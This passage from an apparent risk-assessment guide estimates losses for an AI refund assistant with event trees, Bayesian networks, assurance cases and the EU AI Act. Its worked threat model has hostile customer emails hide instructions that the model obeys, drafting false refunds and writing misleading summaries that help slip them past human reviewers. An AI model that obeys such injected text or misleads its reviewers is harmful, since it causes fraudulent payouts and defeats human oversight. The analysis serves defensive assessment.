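| The model obeys | Tests of the model in its live configuration | 5% | 0.5 |
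| The clerk misses the bad draft | Planted drafts | 40% | 0.2 |

Each success costs $200, so the average loss is

10 × 5% × 40% × $200 = $40 a month.

Most months would bring no loss. Each email has a 2% chance of succeeding, so the chance of at least one false refund in a month is about 18%. Over a year the retailer would expect two or three false refunds, costing $480 in total on average.

The assessor can now change one level at a time.

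| Level | Change | Average monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $40 |
| Human interaction | No clerk reviews the drafts | $100 |
| Architecture | The payment limit rises to $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Model | The model obeys 0.5% of hidden instructions | $4 |
| Workflow | Ten attackers send 20 emails each | $800 |

In the last row, the attackers succeed four times a month on average. The formula for repeated tries gives each attacker a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, so only about three of the ten get any money, some of them more than once.

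Changing one input can also change others. A $5,000 limit would probably attract more fraudsters, and ten persistent attackers would then cost the retailer $20,000 a month, 500 times the original figure. The assessor should therefore ask who would behave differently because of each change.

The retailer also loses money without any attacker. Under the earlier assumptions, accidental errors would cost $6,000 a month if nobody checked the drafts. If the clerks miss 40% of these errors too, the retailer still loses $2,400 a month. Probabilities multiply along each path and losses from separate paths add up, so wrong refunds cost about $2,440 a month in total, nearly all of it from accidental errors.

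### When one failure makes another more likely

Multiplying 5% by 40% is correct only if the clerk misses 40% of the drafts in which the model has obeyed an attacker. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given that",

P(model obeys and clerk misses) = P(model obeys) × P(clerk misses | model obeys).

The figure may be higher if the clerk relies on the model's summary, which the same instruction may have corrupted. If she then misses 90% of these drafts, the loss rises to $90 a month, close to the $100 it would be with no clerk. The assessor therefore needs to measure the catch rate with some planted drafts that carry the kind of false summary a manipulated model would write.

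An attacker's skill can link the two failures even when the screen is well designed. Suppose half the hostile emails are crude, and the model obeys 1% of them and the clerk misses 10% of the resulting drafts. The other half are skilful, and the model obeys 9% of them and the clerk misses 70% of the resulting drafts. The averages across the two halves are still 5% and 40%, but the loss is $64 a month instead of $40, because the emails most likely to fool the model are also the most likely to fool the clerk.

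Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that inputs are independent, which they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Checking every pair of inputs for a link soon becomes impractical, because n inputs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. Estimating the links also adds uncertainty, so a short tree is often better than a detailed one. The refund assistant's calculation has four inputs and six pairs, few enough for the assessor to consider each.

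### Common causes

A common cause is one fault that disables several controls at once. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that an attacker uses a flaw to take over the server that runs the model, and that the resulting leak costs the retailer $2 million. The average loss is $10,000 a year, or about $833 a month. A better model or a more careful clerk would not reduce this loss, because the attacker bypasses both.

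Common causes of failure matter most when a system seems to have many layers of protection. If three independent controls each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a million. If all three run on a machine that an attacker has a 0.5% chance of taking over that year, the chance is at least 0.5%, or 5,000 times as high.

To find common causes, the assessor writes down what each control depends on and looks for anything that appears more than once.

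| Control | Machine it runs on | Information it relies on | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's resistance to hidden instructions | Rented server | Customer's email | Analyst |
| Check on the decision and amount in the draft | Rented server | Draft and order record | Contractor |
| Clerk's review | Office computer | Email, draft and order record | Customer service manager |
| $200 limit | Payment machine | Amount in the approved request | Finance department |

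The first two controls both depend on the rented server, so an attacker who took it over would defeat both. The automatic check and the clerk both rely on the order record, so someone who could alter the order database might get a false claim past both. The $200 limit shares no dependencies with the other controls, which makes it more valuable than its simplicity suggests.

The $833 is an average that the retailer would never pay. In a typical year it would lose nothing, and in about one year in 200 it would lose $2 million, which might bankrupt it. The assessor should report the chance and the size of this loss separately. She also shouldn't count the loss towards the $3,000 limit, which covers wrong refunds, not leaks.

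### Using ranges instead of single figures

The assessor doesn't know any of these inputs exactly. Suppose she thinks that between 5 and 50 hostile emails arrive each month, that the model obeys between 1% and 15% of them, and that the clerks miss between 30% and 50% of the bad drafts. The loss then ranges from $3 a month, with every input at its lowest, to $750 a month, with every input at its highest.

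The highest figure is 250 times the lowest, and most of that spread comes from two inputs. The number of emails varies by a factor of 10 and the model's rate by a factor of 15, but the clerks' rate varies by less than 2. Planting more drafts would therefore hardly narrow the estimate. Searching last year's emails for hidden text, or running more attacks on the model, would narrow it much more. This way of finding which inputs matter most is called sensitivity analysis.

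The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this by drawing a random value for each input, calculating the loss and repeating the process thousands of times. The assessor can then report, for example, the range that contains 90% of the results. But drawing each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent, which is the same mistake as in the earlier example of the clerk and the summary.

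### Published methods

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a more elaborate version of the same calculation. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the method combines the frequency of initiating events, the chance that an attacker completes every step, and the size of the harm. Experts use an AI model's test scores to estimate how the model would change each input, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to criminals who use AI to break into computers. Some of the estimates in this work came from language models instead of human experts. Language models are cheaper, but using AI to estimate the risk of AI is circular unless somebody checks the estimates against real outcomes.

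*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the methods used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't carry over to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how it behaves. In their method, an assessor instead places likelihood and severity in broad bands and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

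Bands show uncertainty better than single figures, but they can be too wide to help choose between options. With bands a factor of ten wide, the email path causes 1 to 10 losses a year of $100 to $1,000 each, or $100 to $10,000 a year in total. The server path causes 0.001 to 0.01 losses a year of $1 million to $10 million each, or $1,000 to $100,000 a year in total. These totals overlap, although the single figures ($480 and $10,000 a year) differ by a factor of about 20.

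A Bayesian network is better suited to inputs that depend on one another. It is a diagram whose boxes are variables, such as an attacker's skill, and whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. In a network for the refund assistant, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to both the model's failure and the clerk's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous.

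An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from a result to its causes. In the example with crude and skilful emails, half of all hostile emails are skilful, but once a false refund has gone out, the probability that a skilful email caused it is 98%. The retailer would then know to look for more skilful emails.

The assessor can update the network's estimates with new evidence. An expert's opinion can count as a number of imaginary tests, with more tests for a more confident expert. If an expert's estimate of 5% counts as 100 tests with 5 failures, and the assessor then runs 300 real tests with 3 failures, the new estimate is 8/400, or 2%. At that rate, the email path's loss would fall from $40 to $16 a month.

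However, someone has to supply a probability for every combination of causes, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A yes/no variable that depends on ten other yes/no variables needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show fraudsters responding to a higher limit and the retailer then responding to the fraudsters. Its inputs may be biased too. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate a threat such as phishing to sell protection against it.

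Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that would estimate risk continuously while a system runs. It would compare the system's behaviour with what it had predicted, infer which component was the likely source of any difference, and restrict that component. It divides the total risk R among data, hardware and models:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(models).

Banerjee and Raju state that this is a working allocation, not a claim that the three parts are causally independent. Effects that arise from several parts together have to go into one or more of the three terms.

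This caveat applies to the refund assistant, where the $40 loss occurs only if the model obeys and the clerk misses the draft. Preventing either failure would save the whole $40, so there is no single correct way to split it between them. The formula also has no term for people. If the retailer put the $40 under "models" and then removed the clerk, the model's share would rise to $100 even though the model had not changed. A sum works better for separate paths, such as the email and the server flaw.

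| Method | What it needs | Evidence that its estimates are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree with single figures | A frequency, a chance for each branch and a cost | Depends on the tests behind each input; the retailer can compare the total with frauds it discovers |
| Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI | A broad search for harms, and recorded reasons for each band | Long use of the original method in other industries, but no record of AI catastrophes to check against |
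| Bayesian network | Variables, the links between them, probabilities for each combination and regular updates | Uses in shipping, ecology and chemical plants; only proposed tests for AI risk |
| CENTRY | A constant record of inputs and outputs, past cases with known causes and a way to restrict components | Mathematical proofs that hold under stated conditions, and an example with invented numbers; no experiments yet |

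*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that models of catastrophic AI risk have no record comparable to the past floods that insurers can use to check flood models. Its authors include people who developed three of the methods above, so they had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. The paper's description of the adapted probabilistic risk assessment as "robust and defensible" deserves more caution, because Wisakanto, who helped develop that method, is a co-author.

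The event tree is probably enough for the retailer. The retailer could add a small Bayesian network if it had several controls that might fail together and someone to keep the network up to date. CENTRY is not ready for a decision that involves real money.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

The total is based on guesses but looks official. Nobody has counted the hostile emails, and the model's 5% could be wrong by a factor of ten. A figure such as $40 may discourage people from asking where it came from, and adding detail can make a weak estimate look more reliable than it is. A sceptical manager could fairly object to the total for these reasons, especially if the assessor reports "$40" without a range.

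However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that two risk models may give very different figures for the damage and still rank the possible remedies in the same order. Suppose a second analyst assumes 100 hostile emails a month, of which the model obeys 10%, and that the clerk misses 60% of those. Her estimate is $1,200, 30 times the first analyst's. Both analysts would still find that a model that obeys one-tenth as often prevents 90% of the loss, while halving the payment limit prevents 50%.

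Both analysts multiplied the same four inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They would also disagree about which path to fix first. Using the better model would save $36 a month by the first estimate and $1,080 by the second, while removing the server flaw would save $833 by either.

The assessor can work out how wrong her estimate would have to be to change the decision. The email path costs as much as the server path only if fraudsters succeed more than four times a month, about 21 times her estimate. The retailer can check for this in customer accounts it later closed for fraud. If it finds two cases in a year, the server should probably come first.

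Real losses can also reveal a bad estimate. The retailer expects 2.4 successful attacks a year. If that estimate were right, six or more would occur in only about 4% of years, so finding six would be a good reason to revise it. Finding none would be a weaker reason, because some frauds stay hidden.

The assessor can often rank remedies using a rough estimate. But to show that losses will stay below $3,000, she needs a cautious upper estimate. Her tree leaves out every path she didn't think of, so its total is better understood as a lower bound on the risk.

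### Choosing where to place a control

Once the assessor has the paths and ranges, she can compare controls at different levels. She estimates how much each control would save, and checks which paths it affects and whether it shares a dependency with another control. The effects in the table are assumptions.

| Control | Level | Assumed effect | Average saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model that obeys 0.5% of hidden instructions | Model | The email path's loss falls from $40 to $4 | $36 |
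| Restrict which machines can reach the server | Code | The yearly chance of a takeover falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $667 |
| Delete emails and records from the server after each draft | Architecture | The cost of a leak falls from $2 million to $500,000 | $625 |
| Rent an unshared GPU | Hardware | The yearly chance of a takeover falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | $167 |

These savings can't be added together. Restricting access and deleting the data would save a combined $1,292 a month if they could, which is more than the original $833 loss. With both in place, the remaining loss is about $42, so the true saving is $792. The assessor has to recalculate after each choice, because a control that looked valuable on its own may save little once another is in place.

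Deleting the data has an advantage not shown in the table: it limits the damage however the attacker got in, including through flaws that nobody has reported. Restricting access to the server does nothing about a malicious package already on it. When the chance of an attack is hard to estimate, reducing the harm is often the safer choice. The assessor can also easily check that the data was deleted by looking for old emails on the server.

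The unshared GPU would add $500 a month in rent, which is more than it would save on average. The retailer could still decide to pay for it, because its limit is no leaks, and average savings don't measure how close it is to meeting that limit.

The managers originally asked whether to pay refunds under $50 without a clerk's approval. Suppose the 6,000 small claims average $25 and the other 4,000 average $112.50, which keeps the overall average at $60. With a 1% error rate, the retailer would lose $1,500 a month on small claims if nobody reviewed them. It would lose $4,500 on large claims without review, or $1,800 if the clerks still missed 40% of the errors. With only the large claims reviewed, the total loss would be $3,300 a month, which is above the retailer's limit.

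If fraudsters all switched to claiming $49 but sent no more emails than before, the email path would lose about $25 a month. The clerks would then have to miss fewer than 33% of the errors in large claims to keep the total under $3,000. A trial with planted drafts could show whether their extra time for each large claim is enough.

The retailer could also have the payment tool check small refunds against the warehouse and order records. If this stopped half the errors in small claims, total losses would be under $2,600 a month even if the clerks got no better. The check would run on a different machine from the model, and a programmer could test it in an afternoon. But if the warehouse is slow to record its inspections, honest customers will wait longer for their money, so the trial should count late refunds as well as wrong ones.

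## Judging whether an assessment is complete, and when to repeat it

The managers who asked for the assessment of the refund assistant can check whether each conclusion has evidence, who produced that evidence, and whether the system has changed since. They can do this even though they can't repeat the tests and few of them could tell a strong set of attacks from a weak one. A company that buys a finished AI product can check the supplier's assessment in the same way.

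### Evidence to ask for at each level

| Level | Evidence to ask for | Sign that it is missing | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The harms, the losses the managers will tolerate, and a trial of reversing an action | Nobody has tried to recall a payment | The manager responsible for refunds |
| Human interaction | The reviewers' catch rate and false rejection rate, for each type of bad draft | "A human reviews every decision", with no figures | The reviewers' manager |
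| Architecture | A drawing of every route in and out, and the results of attempts to cross each boundary | Limits that exist only in the system prompt | The programmer who connected the parts |
| Model | Results for the exact version, with the number of tries per attack and a separate count for each harmful action | One average score from a fixed list of attacks | The model's developer or outside testers |
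| Adaptation | Results from before and after the latest change, in the live configuration | Results that predate the fine-tuning | Whoever trains the model and edits the prompt |
| Code | The installed packages with their hashes, and how long the last few security updates took | An undated scan, or a list that nobody has compared with the server | Whoever maintains the software |
| Firmware and hardware | The type of card, who shares it, which protections are on, and which attacks they have withstood | A blank row, or a general security certificate | The owner of the machines |

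An assessment can be complete even if the assessor couldn't get the evidence for a row, as long as she recorded the level as unknown and a named manager accepted the risk. Writing a reassuring sentence without evidence is worse than admitting the gap, because nobody will go back to check the sentence.

The managers should also pick two or three figures themselves and ask for the records behind them. For a claim that clerks catch 60% of bad drafts, they can ask how many drafts the assessor planted, of which types and in which months. They should then look for at least one attack path that crosses several levels, because a single fault may defeat several controls at once even when each of the seven chapters ends in "low risk".

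### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a requirement in a particular use. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

The assessor can defend the claim that one manipulated email cannot make the retailer pay out more than $200. A broader claim, that manipulated emails cannot cause a loss above $200, would be false, because twenty emails could cost $4,000 and the cost of a leak has no such ceiling. The narrower claim needs four supporting claims.

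| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption it rests on | Level of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds leave only through the payment tool | A month of bank records matches the tool's log | No other program holds the bank password | Code |
| The tool refuses any amount above $200 | It refused a test order for $201 | The payment machine still runs the version she tested | Code |
| The tool pays only once for each email | It refused the second of two identical approvals | The inbox numbers the emails, and the model can't change the numbers | Architecture |
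| Nobody can change the tool from the rented server | Her attempts from that server failed | The two machines share no hardware or passwords | Firmware and hardware |

The argument is that if all four hold, one email can move at most $200, whatever the model writes or the clerk approves. Tests of the model and the clerks are therefore irrelevant to this claim, but they are essential to the claim that wrong refunds stay below $3,000 a month.

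A reader should look for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is still true. If the contractor moved the payment tool to the rented server, the tool would still refuse $201 in a test, but an attacker who took over the server could raise the limit. An assessor who tested only daytime approvals would also miss it if the overnight run of unfinished payments skipped the check for duplicates.

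People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so somebody else should spend a day trying to find flaws in the argument. An assurance case for the whole system would take a long time to write, so the retailer could reasonably cover only the one or two claims its decision depends on.

### Changes that void earlier evidence

Each piece of evidence describes the system as it was on the day of the test. The table lists common changes to the system and the levels the assessor has to reassess after each.

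| Change | Levels to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model, adaptation, human interaction | It may make different mistakes, which the clerks may be worse at noticing |
| Edited prompt or setting | Adaptation; human interaction if the drafts look different | The same weights can give different answers |
| New tool | Workflow, human interaction, architecture, adaptation, code | The system can take new actions, through new software |
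| Wider permission, such as a higher payment limit | Workflow, human interaction, architecture | The worst loss grows, and more fraudsters may try |
| New user group, such as customers in another country | Workflow, human interaction, model, adaptation | The law and the emails differ from those in the tests |
| New library or inference server | Code, adaptation | It may contain new flaws or change some drafts |
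| New host | Firmware and hardware, code, architecture | Other people may share or control the machine |

After any of these changes, the assessor also recalculates the combined estimate. She doesn't have to repeat everything. A new prompt, for example, doesn't affect whether the payment tool refuses $201.

Evidence can also go out of date when nothing in the system has changed, as happened when GPUThor got past error correction. The retailer therefore needs a date for the next review as well as a list of changes. It also needs somebody to notice the changes, because the version number for the whole configuration will show that a prompt was edited but not that the customer service team has started using the assistant for a second brand.

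### A move to shared GPUs

Suppose the retailer acted on the assessment and rented an unshared GPU. Six months later the cloud company stops offering that option and moves the assistant to a GPU that several customers share.

The assessor starts with the hardware and asks the cloud company the same questions about the new card that she asked about the old one. An A6000 would bring back the whole problem, while an A10 would be less worrying because GPUThor caused no bit flips on it.

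She then returns to the code level and again lists every password on the machine, because an intruder who took over the host could read them all. At the architecture level, she adds the other customers to the drawing and confirms that the payment tool is still on a separate machine and that the server still deletes emails after each draft.

The weights, prompt and workflow are the same, but a different card may round numbers slightly differently, so she runs the fixed set of refund emails once. If the drafts match, the earlier tests of the model and the clerks still hold.

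The claim about the $200 limit still holds, but the evidence that nobody outside the retailer can read customers' addresses is no longer valid. Under the earlier assumptions, sharing adds $167 a month to the average loss, or about $42 if deleting the emails has cut the cost of a leak to $500,000. The retailer's limit is no leaks, so neither figure is enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The managers have to move to another host or accept the new risk in writing.

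This work might take three days, but the retailer can do it only if it knows about the move. The contract should require the cloud company to give notice before it changes the card or who shares it.

### The Defense Department's guidebook

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns military test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can alter them. Rapid configuration changes also make it harder to generalise from any one test.

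Like an assessment by levels, the guidebook covers the data, the models trained on them and the systems around those models. It puts more emphasis on involving testers from the start of development, so that they can help write testable requirements and influence the plan for how people will use the system. For example, testers can check that "the tool never pays more than $200", but they can't check that "refunds are fair" until somebody defines fairness.

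The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design has a certain property. The retailer could use them on its payment tool, whose rules are short and exact. Proving that the model never drafts a wrong refund is much further off, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a wrong refund for every possible email.

The first edition leaves the special problems of testing generative AI to later editions, so it offers limited help with a model that writes text. It is also meant for organisations with test teams. A retailer with two IT staff can test early and often, but can't run the whole programme.

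### What a customer can demand under the EU AI Act

A recipient who finds a gap in the evidence may be legally entitled to the missing evidence. The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and on providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or certain other kinds of content, such as images from text.

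The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models.

| Duties | Who has them | Date they apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
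| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system that was on the market before the legal requirements started to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This legal trigger is narrower than the technical reasons to repeat an assessment. For example, moving to shared GPUs might leave the system's design unchanged but invalidate the earlier evidence on leaks.

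If the retailer operated in the EU, it would probably be both provider and deployer of the refund assistant, because it built the system for its own use. Annex III doesn't list refund decisions, so the high-risk duties would probably not apply. Fine-tuning the model would not make the retailer the provider of a new one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission sets the threshold for that at more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the 50,000 old decisions averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the analyst trained the model on them three times, the fine-tuning would have used 150 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion, the fine-tuning took roughly 0.0015% as much computing.

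The retailer can demand only limited information from the model's developer. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model's provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This requirement does not cover deployers, so a company that only uses a finished assistant has to ask the assistant's provider. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results. Regulators can request test results, but a customer can only argue that it needs some of them to understand the model's limitations, which the documentation is supposed to explain.

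The developer of the retailer's open-weight model may not have to give system builders this documentation. The developer is exempt if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, the weights and certain other information have been published, and the model doesn't pose systemic risks. The developer must still publish a summary of the training content, which would give the assessor a starting point for her questions about poisoned data.

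Customers have stronger rights when a system is high-risk. The system's provider and its suppliers of models, tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Many free and open-source suppliers are exempt. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider under *Article 25*. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. A buyer should check for such an exclusion before signing. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines.

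For most other systems, the customer has to get evidence through the contract. The retailer could ask a model's supplier for test results on the exact version, notice before any replacement, and permission to run its own attacks. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get all of this, in which case it has to treat the level as unknown or choose another supplier.

Knowing which legal category applies doesn't produce any evidence. The IAPP practitioner article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that spend weeks deciding whether they are providers or deployers, and then stop.

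### Early tests of third-party assurance

A supplier has an interest in finding its own product safe, so a customer may prefer an assessment by outsiders. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for this. The assessors interview people in every role, from managers to those the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They grade each stage of the system's life on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how people worked and what resulted. The final report gives one overall grade. The options include "inadequate access", which stops the assessors from presenting missing evidence as a good result.

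Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also showed the process to six experts in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes.

The interviews uncovered problems that no test of a model would reveal. The firm had built its tagging tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, even though there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. In one project, the developers hadn't adequately consulted the intended users, and the organisation never deployed the result. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects also lost knowledge as staff left.

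Most of the experts thought the process was sound and usable. But some warned that different assessors might reach different judgments, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

The two trials are weak grounds for trusting the grades. Kim and colleagues collected no data, model results or documents in either trial, so they tested only half of their method. The private firm had already retired its tool, and the researchers had used that case to develop the grading scale. They also recruited experts through their own contacts, and PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, provided part of the funding. They describe the evidence as exploratory and do not claim that the process improved either system. Still, they cite a review in which about two-thirds of existing tools for responsible AI had no evidence of usability or effectiveness.

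The retailer would benefit most from an outsider on tests where its own staff have a reason to want a good result, such as planting drafts to measure the clerks' catch rate or trying to break through the contractor's boundaries. It doesn't need an outsider for everything.

### How much assessment is enough

Suppose a full assessment of the refund assistant takes 25 days at $1,000 a day. Restricting access to the server and deleting old data together saved an average of $792 a month in the earlier estimate. If these were the only improvements, the assessment would take more than two and a half years to pay for itself, excluding the cost of the controls.

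The levels differ a great deal in value, however. Assessing the code level reveals that too many machines can reach the server. If this takes three of the 25 days, it costs $3,000. Fixing the problem saves $667 a month, so the work pays for itself in less than five months. Skipping this level would have left the retailer with a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing $2 million.

Nobody knows which level contains the serious problem before looking. A reasonable compromise is to spend about half a day on each level and ask what would happen if it failed completely. If the harm is tolerable, the assessor can stop examining that level. For the refund assistant, a complete hardware failure would expose customers' addresses, so the assessor has to examine the hardware more closely. This method can still miss a harm that nobody thought of, but it is much safer than leaving out a level because it is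 unfamiliar.

Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation with little money should assess a system early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. This is good advice for deciding whether to build a system, but an early assessment can't measure how many bad drafts the clerks catch, so the retailer would still need tests before launch.

For a low-consequence system, a much shorter assessment is defensible. Suppose the retailer has a second assistant that answers clerks' questions about the published refund policy. It reads no customer data and can't send or change anything. The minimum would be:

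1. One page that states the worst outcome if each level failed, and names the manager who accepts it.
2. A drawing of what the assistant can reach, and a check that its machine holds no passwords for other systems.
3. Sixty typical questions in the live configuration. If it answers all of them correctly, its error rate on such questions is probably below 5%.
4. A list of its software with versions, and a named person who installs security updates.
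5. A list of changes that would require a fuller assessment, and a review date within a year.

This might take two or three days. The second item matters even for a harmless assistant, because an intruder could use the machine it runs on to reach more valuable ones. The fifth matters because people find new uses for a convenient tool. If clerks start pasting customers' emails into the assistant to ask what the policy says about a customer's case, the assistant holds private data and no longer qualifies for the short assessment.
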